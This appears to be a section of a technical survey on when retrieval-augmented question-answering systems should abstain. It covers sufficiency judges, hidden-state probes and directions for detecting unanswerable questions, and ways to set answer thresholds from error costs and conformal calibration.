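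On HotpotQA, the full system's answers exactly matched the gold answer 43.3% of the time. Removing parts of it had these effects:

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% |
| Gap described in free text instead of fields | 41.5% |
| All retrieved text kept, with no sentence selection | 39.5% |
| Judge without the special training | 39.2% |
| No judge | 27.5% |

Removing the judge lowers performance by 15.8 points, but it takes away both the decision to stop searching and the guidance for the next search, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sufficiency verdict contributes on its own. The full system also takes about 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 0.4 for a single search and answer.

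The judge's mistakes are mostly false rejections. On HotpotQA, it wrongly declared the evidence insufficient in 31.60% of cases and wrongly declared it sufficient in 6.44%. The accompanying chart gives both figures as percentages of all questions. If that is right, the judge rejected well over 31.60% of the sufficient sets, since only some sets were sufficient. The labels are also rough. They count a set as sufficient if the system retrieved every article that the dataset marks as needed, even if the sentence selector then dropped the crucial sentence, so some rejections may have been correct.

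A cautious judge is useful while the system can still search again, but its caution has no effect once the searches run out. One question asks for a national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. The judge correctly labeled the evidence insufficient every time, because the system never retrieved the article on the right district, Valhalla Highlands. After the last search, the reader had to answer anyway and named Cold Spring Historic District. Abstaining when the final verdict was still "insufficient" would have avoided this error, but with a judge this cautious it would also have withheld many correct answers.

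## Reading answerability from the reader's hidden states

A sufficiency judge requires a second model, but the reader has already processed the question and passages by the time it starts to answer. Its hidden states may indicate whether the passages are sufficient even when its reply does not. A small classifier trained on those states, called a probe, can test this with almost no extra computation.

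### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the hidden state at a layer as the token's initial embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far. In most current models, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers therefore usually look at the last token of the prompt, whose state can reflect the question and every passage before the model writes anything.

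Training a linear probe takes three steps:

1. Run the reader on labeled cases and save the last prompt token's hidden state, h, at one layer.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which learns weights w and a constant b so that P(answerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)) matches the labels as well as possible.
3. Repeat this for other layers and keep the one that does best on held-out cases.

The reader's own weights don't change. A simpler method, the difference of means, takes the average state of the n⁺ answerable cases minus the average state of the n⁻ unanswerable ones:

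v = (1/n⁺) Σ_(i answerable) h_i − (1/n⁻) Σ_(j unanswerable) h_j.

The answerability score of a new case is the projection of its state onto this direction, h · v / ‖v‖.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands, and the average state is (4, 3) for answerable cases and (1, −1) for unanswerable ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). A new case with the state (2, 2) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.8. The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, so a threshold halfway between them, at 2.3, would classify the new case as answerable.

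The difference of means doesn't account for how much the states vary within each group. Suppose the two numbers are uncorrelated and, within each group, the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard correction, divides each difference by its variance and gives (3, 0.25), so the second number gets little weight. A logistic probe tends to make a similar adjustment. This usually improves accuracy on examples like those in the training set, but the variation may differ in another dataset.

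### A signal behind overconfident answers

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model encodes that a question is unanswerable even while it makes up an answer. They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. For the last two, they created insufficient cases from the paragraphs closest in meaning to the question or to the missing step.

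For each model and dataset, they trained a probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable cases. Its input was the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, just after the last prompt token. They also tried adding a hint to the prompt about what to reply if the question was unanswerable.

The table gives results for Flan-T5-xxl, the smallest of the three models. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for detecting unanswerable questions, not a measure of word overlap.

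| Dataset | Model's replies, no hint | Model's replies, with hint | Probe, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |

Without the hint, the model answered nearly all the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, but its hidden states separated them well from the answerable ones. The hint alone made the model's replies about as good as the probe at separating them, though it lowered answer quality on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the models. The probe clearly outperformed the hint only on MuSiQue with the two larger models. There, the probe without the hint scored 78.3 for Flan-UL2 and 75.5 for OPT-IML, while the models' replies with the hint scored 67.3 and 54.1.

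As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the initial embedding, before any layer had processed it. This classifier's F1 was only 15 to 48. However, an initial embedding represents only the identity of a single token, so beating this baseline doesn't show that the probe ignores surface cues in the question and passage.

They also tested whether the signal affects what the model writes. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0, they changed the hidden states just enough that no linear classifier could recover answerability from them. The F1 of the model's replies for detecting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure removed some information the model needed for answering. The larger fall in detecting unanswerable questions is still good evidence that this model used the signal, though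 the test covers only one model and dataset.

### Choosing a direction by its effect on abstention

A probe can find a pattern that predicts the label but has no effect on the model's behavior. To avoid this, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, chose their direction by intervening in the model. They computed a difference of means at every layer and at several token positions after the user's instruction. They then added each candidate to the hidden state and measured how much it raised the log-odds of "un", the first token of the reply "unanswerable". They kept the candidate with the largest average effect. (They subtract the answerable average from the unanswerable one, so their scores have the opposite sign to the formula above.)

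Lavi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and RepLiQA, which consists of questions about invented documents. The best layers were near the middle of both models. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, a logistic classifier did slightly better than the direction. Its F1, averaged over the answerable and unanswerable classes, was 86.5 for Llama and 87.8 for Gemma, compared with 83.7 and 82.4 for the direction.

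On datasets not used for training, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction. This comparison makes the direction look better than it is, because a method can detect unanswerable questions by rejecting almost everything. The next table shows some of the results for Llama as pairs, with the percentage of answerable cases accepted first and the percentage of unanswerable cases rejected second.

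| Direction from | Tested on | Original threshold | Threshold reset on the test dataset's validation cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 92.9 / 90.5 | 90.9 / 92.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | 67.1 / 84.7 | 76.1 / 78.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 16.4 / 97.9 | 77.2 / 76.7 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 99.6 / 18.5 | 87.0 / 78.1 |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 28.2 / 96.0 | 29.3 / 95.8 |

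With its original threshold, the SQuAD direction rejected more than four-fifths of the answerable MuSiQue cases. Resetting the threshold largely fixed this, so the direction still ranked the cases fairly well and most of the error came from the threshold. The exception is the last row, where the new threshold hardly helped.

The average F1 is a fairer comparison because it also penalizes rejecting answerable cases. By that measure, the direction with its original threshold beat the classifier by 1.8 to 11.9 points on three of the four unseen datasets but lost by 8.4 to 12.2 points on MuSiQue. The direction did better in most combinations after its threshold was reset with labels from the new dataset, but the classifier's threshold was not reset.

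Lavi and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state. The largest multiple raised abstention to 96.8% on unanswerable questions and 95.2% on answerable ones. Subtracting the same multiple lowered it to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction clearly controls how often the models answer, though this is partly because it was chosen for its effect on abstention. Steering did not make the models better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

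In a manual check of 100 of the method's apparent errors, the direction was wrong in 53 and the dataset's label was wrong in 26. For example, the dataset marked a question about the ileum's location as unanswerable from a passage that described the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. In another 12 cases, the passage contained the answer but didn't clearly connect it to the question.

### Sufficient, insufficient or conflicting passages

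Both of those studies used short contexts that contained only a paragraph or a few. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested sets of five documents, which are closer to what a retriever returns. They took 2,391 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions and built three sets for each:

- **Sufficient:** the document with the answer and four others that a word-matching retriever ranked highly.
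- **Insufficient:** five retrieved documents without the answer.
- **Conflicting:** the document with the answer, a copy altered to give a different answer, and three others.

Huq and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro change the names throughout the documents to stop models from answering from memory. For the *Parasite* question, this would be like giving the director another name and birth year. As a check, they ran the models without documents and found accuracies of 0.24 to 0.36, close to the one-third expected by chance. That check is weak, because a model that answers every question would score one-third on the three labels whatever it remembered. The name changes themselves are a better reason to think that memory didn't help.

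A logistic probe was trained on the hidden state of the last prompt token to choose among the three labels. Its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. The table compares the probe with the best of four prompts that told the model how to respond to missing or conflicting evidence.

| Model | Best prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 0.35 | 0.69 |
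| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.90 |

According to Huq and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-27B had no instruction training, so their poor results with prompts are not surprising. The probe's lead was smaller with Qwen3-4B, which follows such instructions well, and disappeared with gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers. Across the 16 models, the probe labeled insufficient or conflicting sets as sufficient in 6–14% of cases.

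A word-based classifier scored only 0.356, but this doesn't rule out surface cues. The classifier gives each word a fixed weight wherever it appears, so it can't measure whether the question's words also appear in the documents. The retriever could choose only from documents belonging to other questions in the benchmark, so its choices were probably easier to reject than near misses from all of Wikipedia. In the conflicting sets, two of the five documents were nearly identical, which is an even simpler cue. The results therefore show that the hidden states differ between the three kinds of set, but not that this difference comes from checking whether an answer follows.

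Small changes in the prompt's wording had little effect on the probe's accuracy, but putting the question before the documents lowered it. Accuracy also fell when a probe trained on prompts with five documents was tested on prompts with 20, from 0.84 to 0.68 with Llama-3.2-3B but only from 0.86 to 0.81 with Qwen3-4B.

On RAGTruth, a collection of answers to more natural retrieval questions, four probes reached an accuracy of 0.84–0.92 without further training. Their F1 averaged over the two classes was only 0.63–0.65, which suggests they did poorly on the rarer class. RAGTruth has no label for conflicts, so this test covered only the decision whether to answer.

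### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe combines thousands of numbers, and its weights are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that reconstructs a hidden state from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept, so a feature for answerability might work on many kinds of questions.

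In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 for a feature that indicates whether a passage answers a question, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer. With 2,000 examples from SQuAD 2.0, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on other SQuAD questions, and a linear probe reached about 0.9.

Neither the features nor the ordinary probe transferred reliably to four other datasets. Some features did well on equations with a missing variable, and a few matched the probe on another set of questions about short passages, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. Every dataset had at least one feature with an accuracy above 0.8, but searching on SQuAD often failed to find it. Combining up to five features helped on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The probe's transfer also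 varied widely with the random sample of SQuAD questions used to train it.

The failure on the celebrity dataset is less relevant to retrieval than it looks. Each short text in that dataset mentions either a famous actor or an invented person, and the question asks for that person's age. The text never gives the age, so it is insufficient in both cases, and the "answerable" label means only that the model may know the actor. A good sufficiency score should therefore fail on this dataset. The poor results on yes-or-no questions are more worrying, because some of the passages in those datasets settle the question and others don't.

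### Surface cues and the claim that a model "knows"

These results have led to claims that a model knows when it can't answer. The weakest version of this claim is that a probe can recover the answerability label from the hidden state. A stronger version is that the hidden state represents answerability itself, rather than features that correlate with it in one dataset.

In Wagner's tests, hidden-state probes reached an AUROC of 0.97–0.99 on SelfAware, but this is less impressive given that word counts alone reached 0.87. On the natural questions in CREPE, where word counts reached only 0.59, the probes fell to 0.69–0.73. A difference of means did slightly better there than the trained probes, at 0.74–0.78.

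Probes trained on SelfAware still scored 0.65–0.70 on CREPE, almost as well as those trained on CREPE. Wagner also used a probe to decide which CREPE questions should get an instruction to check for false premises. When the probe selected 35% of the questions for this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. With random selection, it challenged 26% and 20%.

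The signal also reflects more than whether the model will answer correctly. Wagner left answerable questions that the model got wrong out of the probes' training data, and the probes still separated those questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98. That test used SelfAware, so the questions' wording probably helped too.

All of Wagner's questions came without passages. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, included two datasets with passages and six recent models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. For each MuSiQue question, they made a version with insufficient passages by replacing a needed paragraph with the most similar one that lacked the missing answer. A word-based classifier scored 0.48 on these pairs, which is no better than chance and at least 0.44 below the probes.

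This is better evidence that the probes detect something beyond individual words. But a classifier that saw only the passages did well on the MuSiQue pairs that Chen and colleagues built, so cues in the passages alone may also have helped the probes here.

### Transfer depends on the kind of gap

Kamiński and colleagues found that probes transferred fairly well between datasets where the passages lacked the needed information. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue had an AUROC of 0.84–0.90, and those trained on MuSiQue and tested on SQuAD 2.0 had an AUROC of 0.77–0.90. This is a demanding test because the two datasets build their insufficient cases in different ways. However, AUROC measures only ranking, and Lavi and colleagues found that the threshold may need resetting even if the ranking remains accurate.

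Results were much less stable when questions were unanswerable for other reasons. Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46–0.57 on one set of math problems with missing information. Transfer between math problems and SQuAD ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model, layer and direction of transfer. Kamiński and colleagues couldn't establish whether models represent these kinds of question separately, because the apparent separation weakened when they controlled for wording.

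The signal can reverse when information arrives gradually. In conversations where users revealed the details of a task one turn at a time, probes trained on single questions scored 0.20–0.55 at the middle and later layers in three of four models. A system that retrieves in several rounds also receives information gradually, so its developers should train and test a probe on the prompts from each round.

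How well a probe works also depends on the unanswerable examples it is trained on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained two versions of their probes on SQuAD 2.0. For the unanswerable examples, one version used passages that failed to answer the question, and the other left the passage blank. On test cases with passages, the first version had an AUROC of 0.947 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.934 with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.923 and 0.904 for the second, a gap that rescaling the scores can't close.

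The gap between the two versions also appeared on RepLiQA, where the first reached 0.99 or higher. But Zhang and colleagues found that simple text features helped predict RepLiQA's labels, which may partly explain why Lavi and colleagues' direction scored highest there too.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Zhang and colleagues treat a probe's accuracy as evidence only that the information is accessible, not that the model uses it. Causal tests can address whether the model uses it, but they vary in strength. Huq and colleagues replaced one case's hidden state with that of a case from another class, and probes at later layers then usually predicted the new class. This shows that the information carries forward through the model, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether to answer.

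They also found that replacing the hidden state substantially changed the wording of 63–83% of generated replies, but a reply can be reworded without switching between answering and abstaining. Their steering test was more direct, and steering made some models more likely to report missing or conflicting evidence. But the test used only insufficient and conflicting sets, so it couldn't show whether the models also began to refuse questions they could answer.

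The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, from a variance-adjusted one to the plain difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for reading. If answerability behaves the same way, a direction chosen for its effect on abstention may be a less accurate detector than one chosen for reading. The slightly lower scores of Lavi and colleagues' direction on its own dataset fit that explanation.

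Sadeghi and Becker also steered three models toward "unknown" on questions asked without passages. Abstention rose by 18–44 percentage points on errors where a model's answers varied, but by only 2–5 points on errors it consistently repeated. Steering can therefore raise abstention in general but have little effect on a model's most confident mistakes.

The erasure and steering results make it likely that some models use an internal signal related to answerability, but they don't establish that this signal is sufficiency as defined for passage sets. They also leave out questions that the model can answer correctly from memory when the passages are insufficient. For example, if a model remembers Bong Joon-ho's birth year, a good score should still be low when the passages are d1 and d3. Huq and colleagues' altered facts prevent a probe from succeeding through memory, but they also exclude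 such questions from the test. A team should include them in its own test.

### What a probe needs in practice

Commercial APIs generally don't expose a model's hidden states. A team that uses a closed reader can run an open model on the same prompt just to get its hidden states, as RINSE's cross-passage check does. The open model doesn't have to match the reader, but the team then has to process the passages twice, which removes the main saving.

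Each model also needs its own probe, because the numbers in one model's hidden state don't correspond to those in another's. Further training can break a model's existing probe. Huq and colleagues found that probes transferred well among fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 1B, but not between those versions and the original. A team that updates its reader should at least retest the probe and will often have to retrain it.

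The studies above trained their probes on fewer than 300 to about 5,000 labeled cases. Fitting a probe to the saved states takes little computation, so most of the effort usually goes into labeling. The labeled cases need to cover the kinds of information the retriever fails to find, with the same prompt format and about the same number of passages as the system where the probe will be used. Some should come from questions the model can answer from memory.

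A probe also has to do better than telling the reader to abstain. Zhang and colleagues converted both the probe's score and the probability of the abstaining reply into probabilities of answerability. For Qwen, the average squared error on SQuAD 2.0 was 0.088 with the probe and 0.097 with the abstaining reply. For Gemma, the errors were 0.099 and 0.119. But when Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to decide whether to abstain on individual questions, it did worse than a one-line instruction. They had trained that probe only on other datasets, so a team with labels from its own system might get a better result.

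## Combining signals and setting thresholds

The simplest rule, abstaining whenever a sufficiency judge or probe rates the passages insufficient, would discard many right answers. Joren and colleagues found that their stronger readers still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when given passages that a judge had labeled insufficient. It is better to treat the label as one signal among several and to set the threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do.

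### When a right answer counts as a success

Joren and colleagues sorted these right answers by how the reader could have reached them.

| Source of the right answer | Example | Do the passages support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | The reader is also right with no passages | No |
| Memory supplies one fact | The passages list a film's actresses but not their television roles | In part |
| Inference supplies a link | The passages say who voices Mickey Mouse, and the reader infers that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to that series | Nearly |
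| Yes-or-no question | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? | No |
| Two options | Which of two bands has more members? | No |
| Ambiguous question | The question asks for the spouse of a cast member, and the reader picks the intended one | Not definitely |
| Very long reasoning | The reader has to cross-reference lists of cycling races and winners by year | Possibly |
| Error by the judge or grader | The passages were sufficient, or the answer was wrong | Varies |

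They don't report how common each type is, but they believe that memory explains most of the right answers.

The system's purpose determines whether a correct answer that the retrieved passages don't support counts as a success. Recalling "1969" from memory is a good answer to a trivia question about Bong Joon-ho, but a failure in a system that must cite its documents. Lucky guesses deserve little credit in either system, because a reader that guesses on yes-or-no questions will get about half of future ones wrong.

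*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) counts any answer to a question the documents don't answer as an error, even if the answer is right. The researchers gave three commercial products the same 1,000 documents and asked each the same 1,000 questions three times. The documents didn't answer 18 of the questions, which gave 54 trials per product. Google's product answered in 53 of those trials and was right in 33, OpenAI's answered in 12 and was right in six, and CustomGPT.ai's answered in nine and was right in six. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate its product from OpenAI's, but Google's clearly answered more often than either.

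### Adding the reader's confidence

Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the reader's confidence in its answer. The label came from FLAMe, the smaller of their two judges. For open models, they measured confidence with P(True), using 20 sampled answers per question. For commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, they asked the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each.

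A logistic regression then learned to predict errors from the two signals. Written as the chance that the answer is right, it has the form

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ · confidence + w₂ · sufficient)),

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0. Suppose that b = −2, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1, and that the system answers only when P(right) is at least 0.8. It then needs a confidence of about 0.60 if the label is "sufficient" and 0.85 if it is "insufficient". The label raises or lowers the required confidence without deciding the matter alone, so a well-remembered answer can still get through.

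Combining the signals raised accuracy by over 10% compared with confidence alone for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, in the range where accuracy was highest. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. This method, called selective generation, runs outside the reader, so it also works with closed models.

The regression gave the label a weight of zero for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, so the label added nothing. Gemma got only 18.4% of these questions right, and Joren and colleagues suggest that confidence already predicted most of its many errors. The label may also have been weak on MuSiQue because FLAMe judges each chunk separately, which suits multi-hop questions poorly.

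In *When to Read Documents or QA History*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2023) trained a reader to output two ratings with each answer: whether the text could answer the question, and how consistently the reader's sampled answers would match the gold answer. They averaged these ratings with the answer's likelihood and used the result to choose between an answer from documents and one from a store of past questions.

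The table shows the average error rate on Natural Questions as coverage varies, so lower is better.

| Score | Answers from documents | Answers from past questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.290 | 0.390 |
| Answerability | 0.307 | 0.293 |
| Consistency | 0.244 | 0.298 |
| Average of all three | 0.240 | 0.289 |

With documents, answerability alone was a slightly worse predictor of errors than likelihood, and consistency provided nearly all the gain. The average was still the best choice in both columns and on TriviaQA.

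### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p). This is positive only when

p > k / (k + 1).

If a wrong answer costs four times what a right one gains, the system should answer only when p is above 0.8. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) runs the calculation in reverse and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t) for a chosen threshold t. (Its example for t = 0.75 gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

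Abstaining may carry a penalty too, for example if a person then has to handle the question. If that penalty is *a* points, the threshold falls to (*k* − *a*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4 and *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.7.

The decision to answer depends on the probability p that the answer is right, which a sufficiency score doesn't measure directly. Suppose a reader is right 95% of the time on sufficient passages and 45% of the time on insufficient ones. If s is the probability that the passages are sufficient, then p = 0.95s + 0.45(1 − s), and p exceeds 0.8 when s exceeds 0.7. With private documents that the reader can't know from training, the second term is close to zero, so s has to exceed about 0.84. The same stricter threshold applies if the system treats unsupported answers as errors.

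The system should apply the threshold itself, because telling the model about the penalty is not enough. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when the stated penalty far outweighed the reward, while their stated confidence stayed about the same.

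The definition of an error can matter as much as the penalty. With a penalty of 9, Do Rosario and colleagues scored CustomGPT.ai's product at 0.645 and Google's at 0.588. If correct answers from memory were accepted, the scores would be about 0.67 and 0.70, and Google's would rank first. Even by that lenient standard, Google's product still lost points by answering questions that the documents didn't cover. It was right in 33 of its 53 attempts at those questions, or 62%, below the 80% it needed to break even at a penalty of 4.

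### Why a new retriever needs a new threshold

Suppose a judge catches 90% of insufficient passage sets and wrongly flags 10% of sufficient ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions under two retrievers.

| Sets that are insufficient | Insufficient sets let through | Sufficient sets let through | Insufficient share of those let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 2.7% |
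| 60% | 60 of 600 | 360 of 400 | 14.3% |

The judge is equally accurate in both rows, but the share of insufficient sets among those it lets through is about five times as large with the second retriever. To bring that share back to 2.7% without flagging more sufficient sets, the judge would have to catch over 98% of the insufficient ones.

A well-calibrated probability needs the same kind of correction as the no-answer threshold described earlier. The odds of sufficiency with the second retriever are one-sixth of those with the first, so a set of passages that had a 90% chance of being sufficient under the first has a 60% chance under the second.

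This assumes that the judge's two error rates stay the same, but a new retriever may change those too. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. For 300 questions, the answer concerned a feature added after the date of the document collection, so no retriever could find it. Adding query rewriting and a reranking model to the retriever made all 12 models less likely to say that they lacked the answer. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also made this response less frequent. A better search probably returns passages that are closer to the question and therefore easier to mistake for ones that contain the answer.

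A team that changes its retriever should label a sample of the new retriever's results and set the threshold again, even if the new retriever finds more answers overall.

### Separate limits on two kinds of error

A threshold on a single score can't control unanswerable questions and wrong answers separately. Wagner used two thresholds, one for an answerability score from a hidden-state probe and one for answer confidence. The system answers only if both scores are high enough.

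He set a limit for each kind of error. The system could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions, and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong. The second limit is very loose, and neither limit caps the error rate among the answers given. In both rows of the retriever example, the judge passes 10% of the insufficient sets and so would meet a 15% limit, even though the share of answered questions with insufficient sets rises from 2.7% to 14.3%.

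Wagner divided the labeled questions into three parts:

1. On the tuning part, he trained the scores and chose the two thresholds.
2. On the certification part, he counted the errors with those thresholds fixed and calculated an upper bound for each error rate.
3. On the test part, he measured how many right answers the system kept.

The second part of the data must be separate because the threshold that performs best out of many on one sample does so partly by luck. Counting its errors on that same sample would underestimate its error rate.

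The upper bound comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is u, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − u)^n. With zero errors in 77 cases, the 95% upper bound is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − u)^77 = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) = 0.038.

Even with zero errors, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 3.8%. Wagner found zero errors with Llama 3.1 8B on the false-premise questions in CREPE. On the test split, the same threshold let through seven of 91 such questions, or 7.7%. This rate was within the 15% limit but above the 3.8% bound, so zero errors on a small sample should be interpreted with caution.

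On SelfAware, the same model met both limits with each of the policies below.

| Policy for Llama 3.1 8B | Right answers kept |
|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 5 of 16 (0.31) |
| Two thresholds | 12 of 16 (0.75) |
| Learned combination of both signals | 13 of 16 (0.81) |

The learned combination beats the two thresholds by one question, but according to Wagner, it doesn't show which signal controls which error. The certification part was also small, with 41 unanswerable questions and 18 that the model got wrong. Even with no errors on those 18, the upper bound on the error rate would be 15%, so this sample could not certify a strict limit on wrong answers.

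Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data. The two-threshold policy met both limits in 68 splits and kept 59% of the right answers on average, so the 75% came from a favorable split. The policy and the learned combination each passed certification with only two of the five models.

His questions came without passages, so designers of retrieval systems must also decide whether a correct answer based on insufficient passages counts as a success or as an answer the system should have withheld.

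### Conformal methods

Conformal methods calculate a threshold from labeled cases. Suppose a team has 99 insufficient passage sets and wants to accept at most 10% of future insufficient sets. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and accepts only sets that score above the 90th. If a new insufficient set comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of accepting the new set is at most 10%.

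The argument holds even if the score is poor, although a poor score will reject many sufficient sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the old ones without changing the probabilities.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) applies this method to individual passages. For each claim, the system returns one group of passages that may support it and another that may contradict it. If the retrieved passages include real support, the first group contains at least some of it with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and the second group has a matching guarantee for contradiction. On a fact-checking dataset with the same kind of cases as the calibration data, the actual rates were within 3.0 percentage points of the target for support and 5.4 for contradiction.

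The guarantee assumes that the retriever found the evidence, so it can't establish whether the passages are sufficient. If the evidence is missing, the system may still return an irrelevant passage that scores highly. The method is more useful for choosing which passages a person should check.

Conformal risk control extends the idea from passing a threshold to any loss between 0 and 1 that doesn't increase as the threshold gets stricter. As *CARE* (2026) states the theorem, one picks the loosest threshold for which

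(total loss on n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for each wrong answer given, a 5% limit with 199 calibration questions allows nine wrong answers, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system abstains from answering. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets five wrong meets a 5% limit, although 25% of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and aims to control the error rate among the answers given.

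Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, do the same for a system with two chances to answer. The system answers from memory if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise it retrieves passages and tries again, answering if its uncertainty is below a second threshold and abstaining if not. For each pair of thresholds, they count the answers given and the errors among them, then calculate how likely that many errors or fewer would be if the true error rate were at the limit, α. With four errors in 100 answers and a limit of 10%, that probability is 0.024, which is good evidence that the pair keeps the error rate below the limit.

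Testing hundreds of pairs this way would let some unsafe ones pass by luck. Dividing the allowed chance of a mistake equally among the pairs prevents this but makes each test very strict. Jia and colleagues instead start with one promising pair and, whenever a pair passes, transfer its share of that chance to slightly looser neighboring pairs. On TriviaQA, the error rate exceeded the target in fewer than 10% of random splits, as intended. But their limit covers only wrong answers, so it allows any number of right answers that no passage supports.

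### When the questions or documents change

Exchangeability is hard to maintain in a working system because its questions, documents and retriever all change. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) used a conformal method to select retrieved text and concluded that the method's guarantee doesn't hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

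A threshold can be too loose when the data change after calibration. Under a distribution shift on FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, Jenkins and Cardei's passage sets included the evidence up to 12.7 points less often than guaranteed. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) made retrieval harder after calibration by adding distracting paragraphs from SQuAD. A threshold calibrated only on final answers then accepted cases with a risk of 0.317, far above its target, while one calibrated on retrieval kept the risk at 0.001. With a risk that low, the second threshold may also have rejected many good cases.

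A threshold can also become too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system calibrated on Natural Questions answered none of the questions in TriviaQA. Adding examples from TriviaQA didn't help, but adding examples from the new dataset did help in the only other transfer tested, which was between two multiple-choice datasets.

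Some thresholds transfer better than this. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds between two datasets of long factual answers, and the error rates stayed broadly in line with their targets, though the trade-off between errors and coverage got worse. This is limited evidence for retrieval systems, because the datasets are similar and the method makes doubtful claims less specific instead of judging passages.

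A score's ranking of cases often holds up better in a new setting than its threshold does. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained an abstention score on one reasoning dataset and tested it on another, where its AUROC was still 0.93. The losses on the second dataset came from the answers and the decision rule. This matches what Lavi and colleagues found with answerability directions, and suggests a team can often keep its score and reset only the threshold. The team still needs labeled cases from the new setting to choose the threshold and check that the ranking has held up.

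### What to do after a low score

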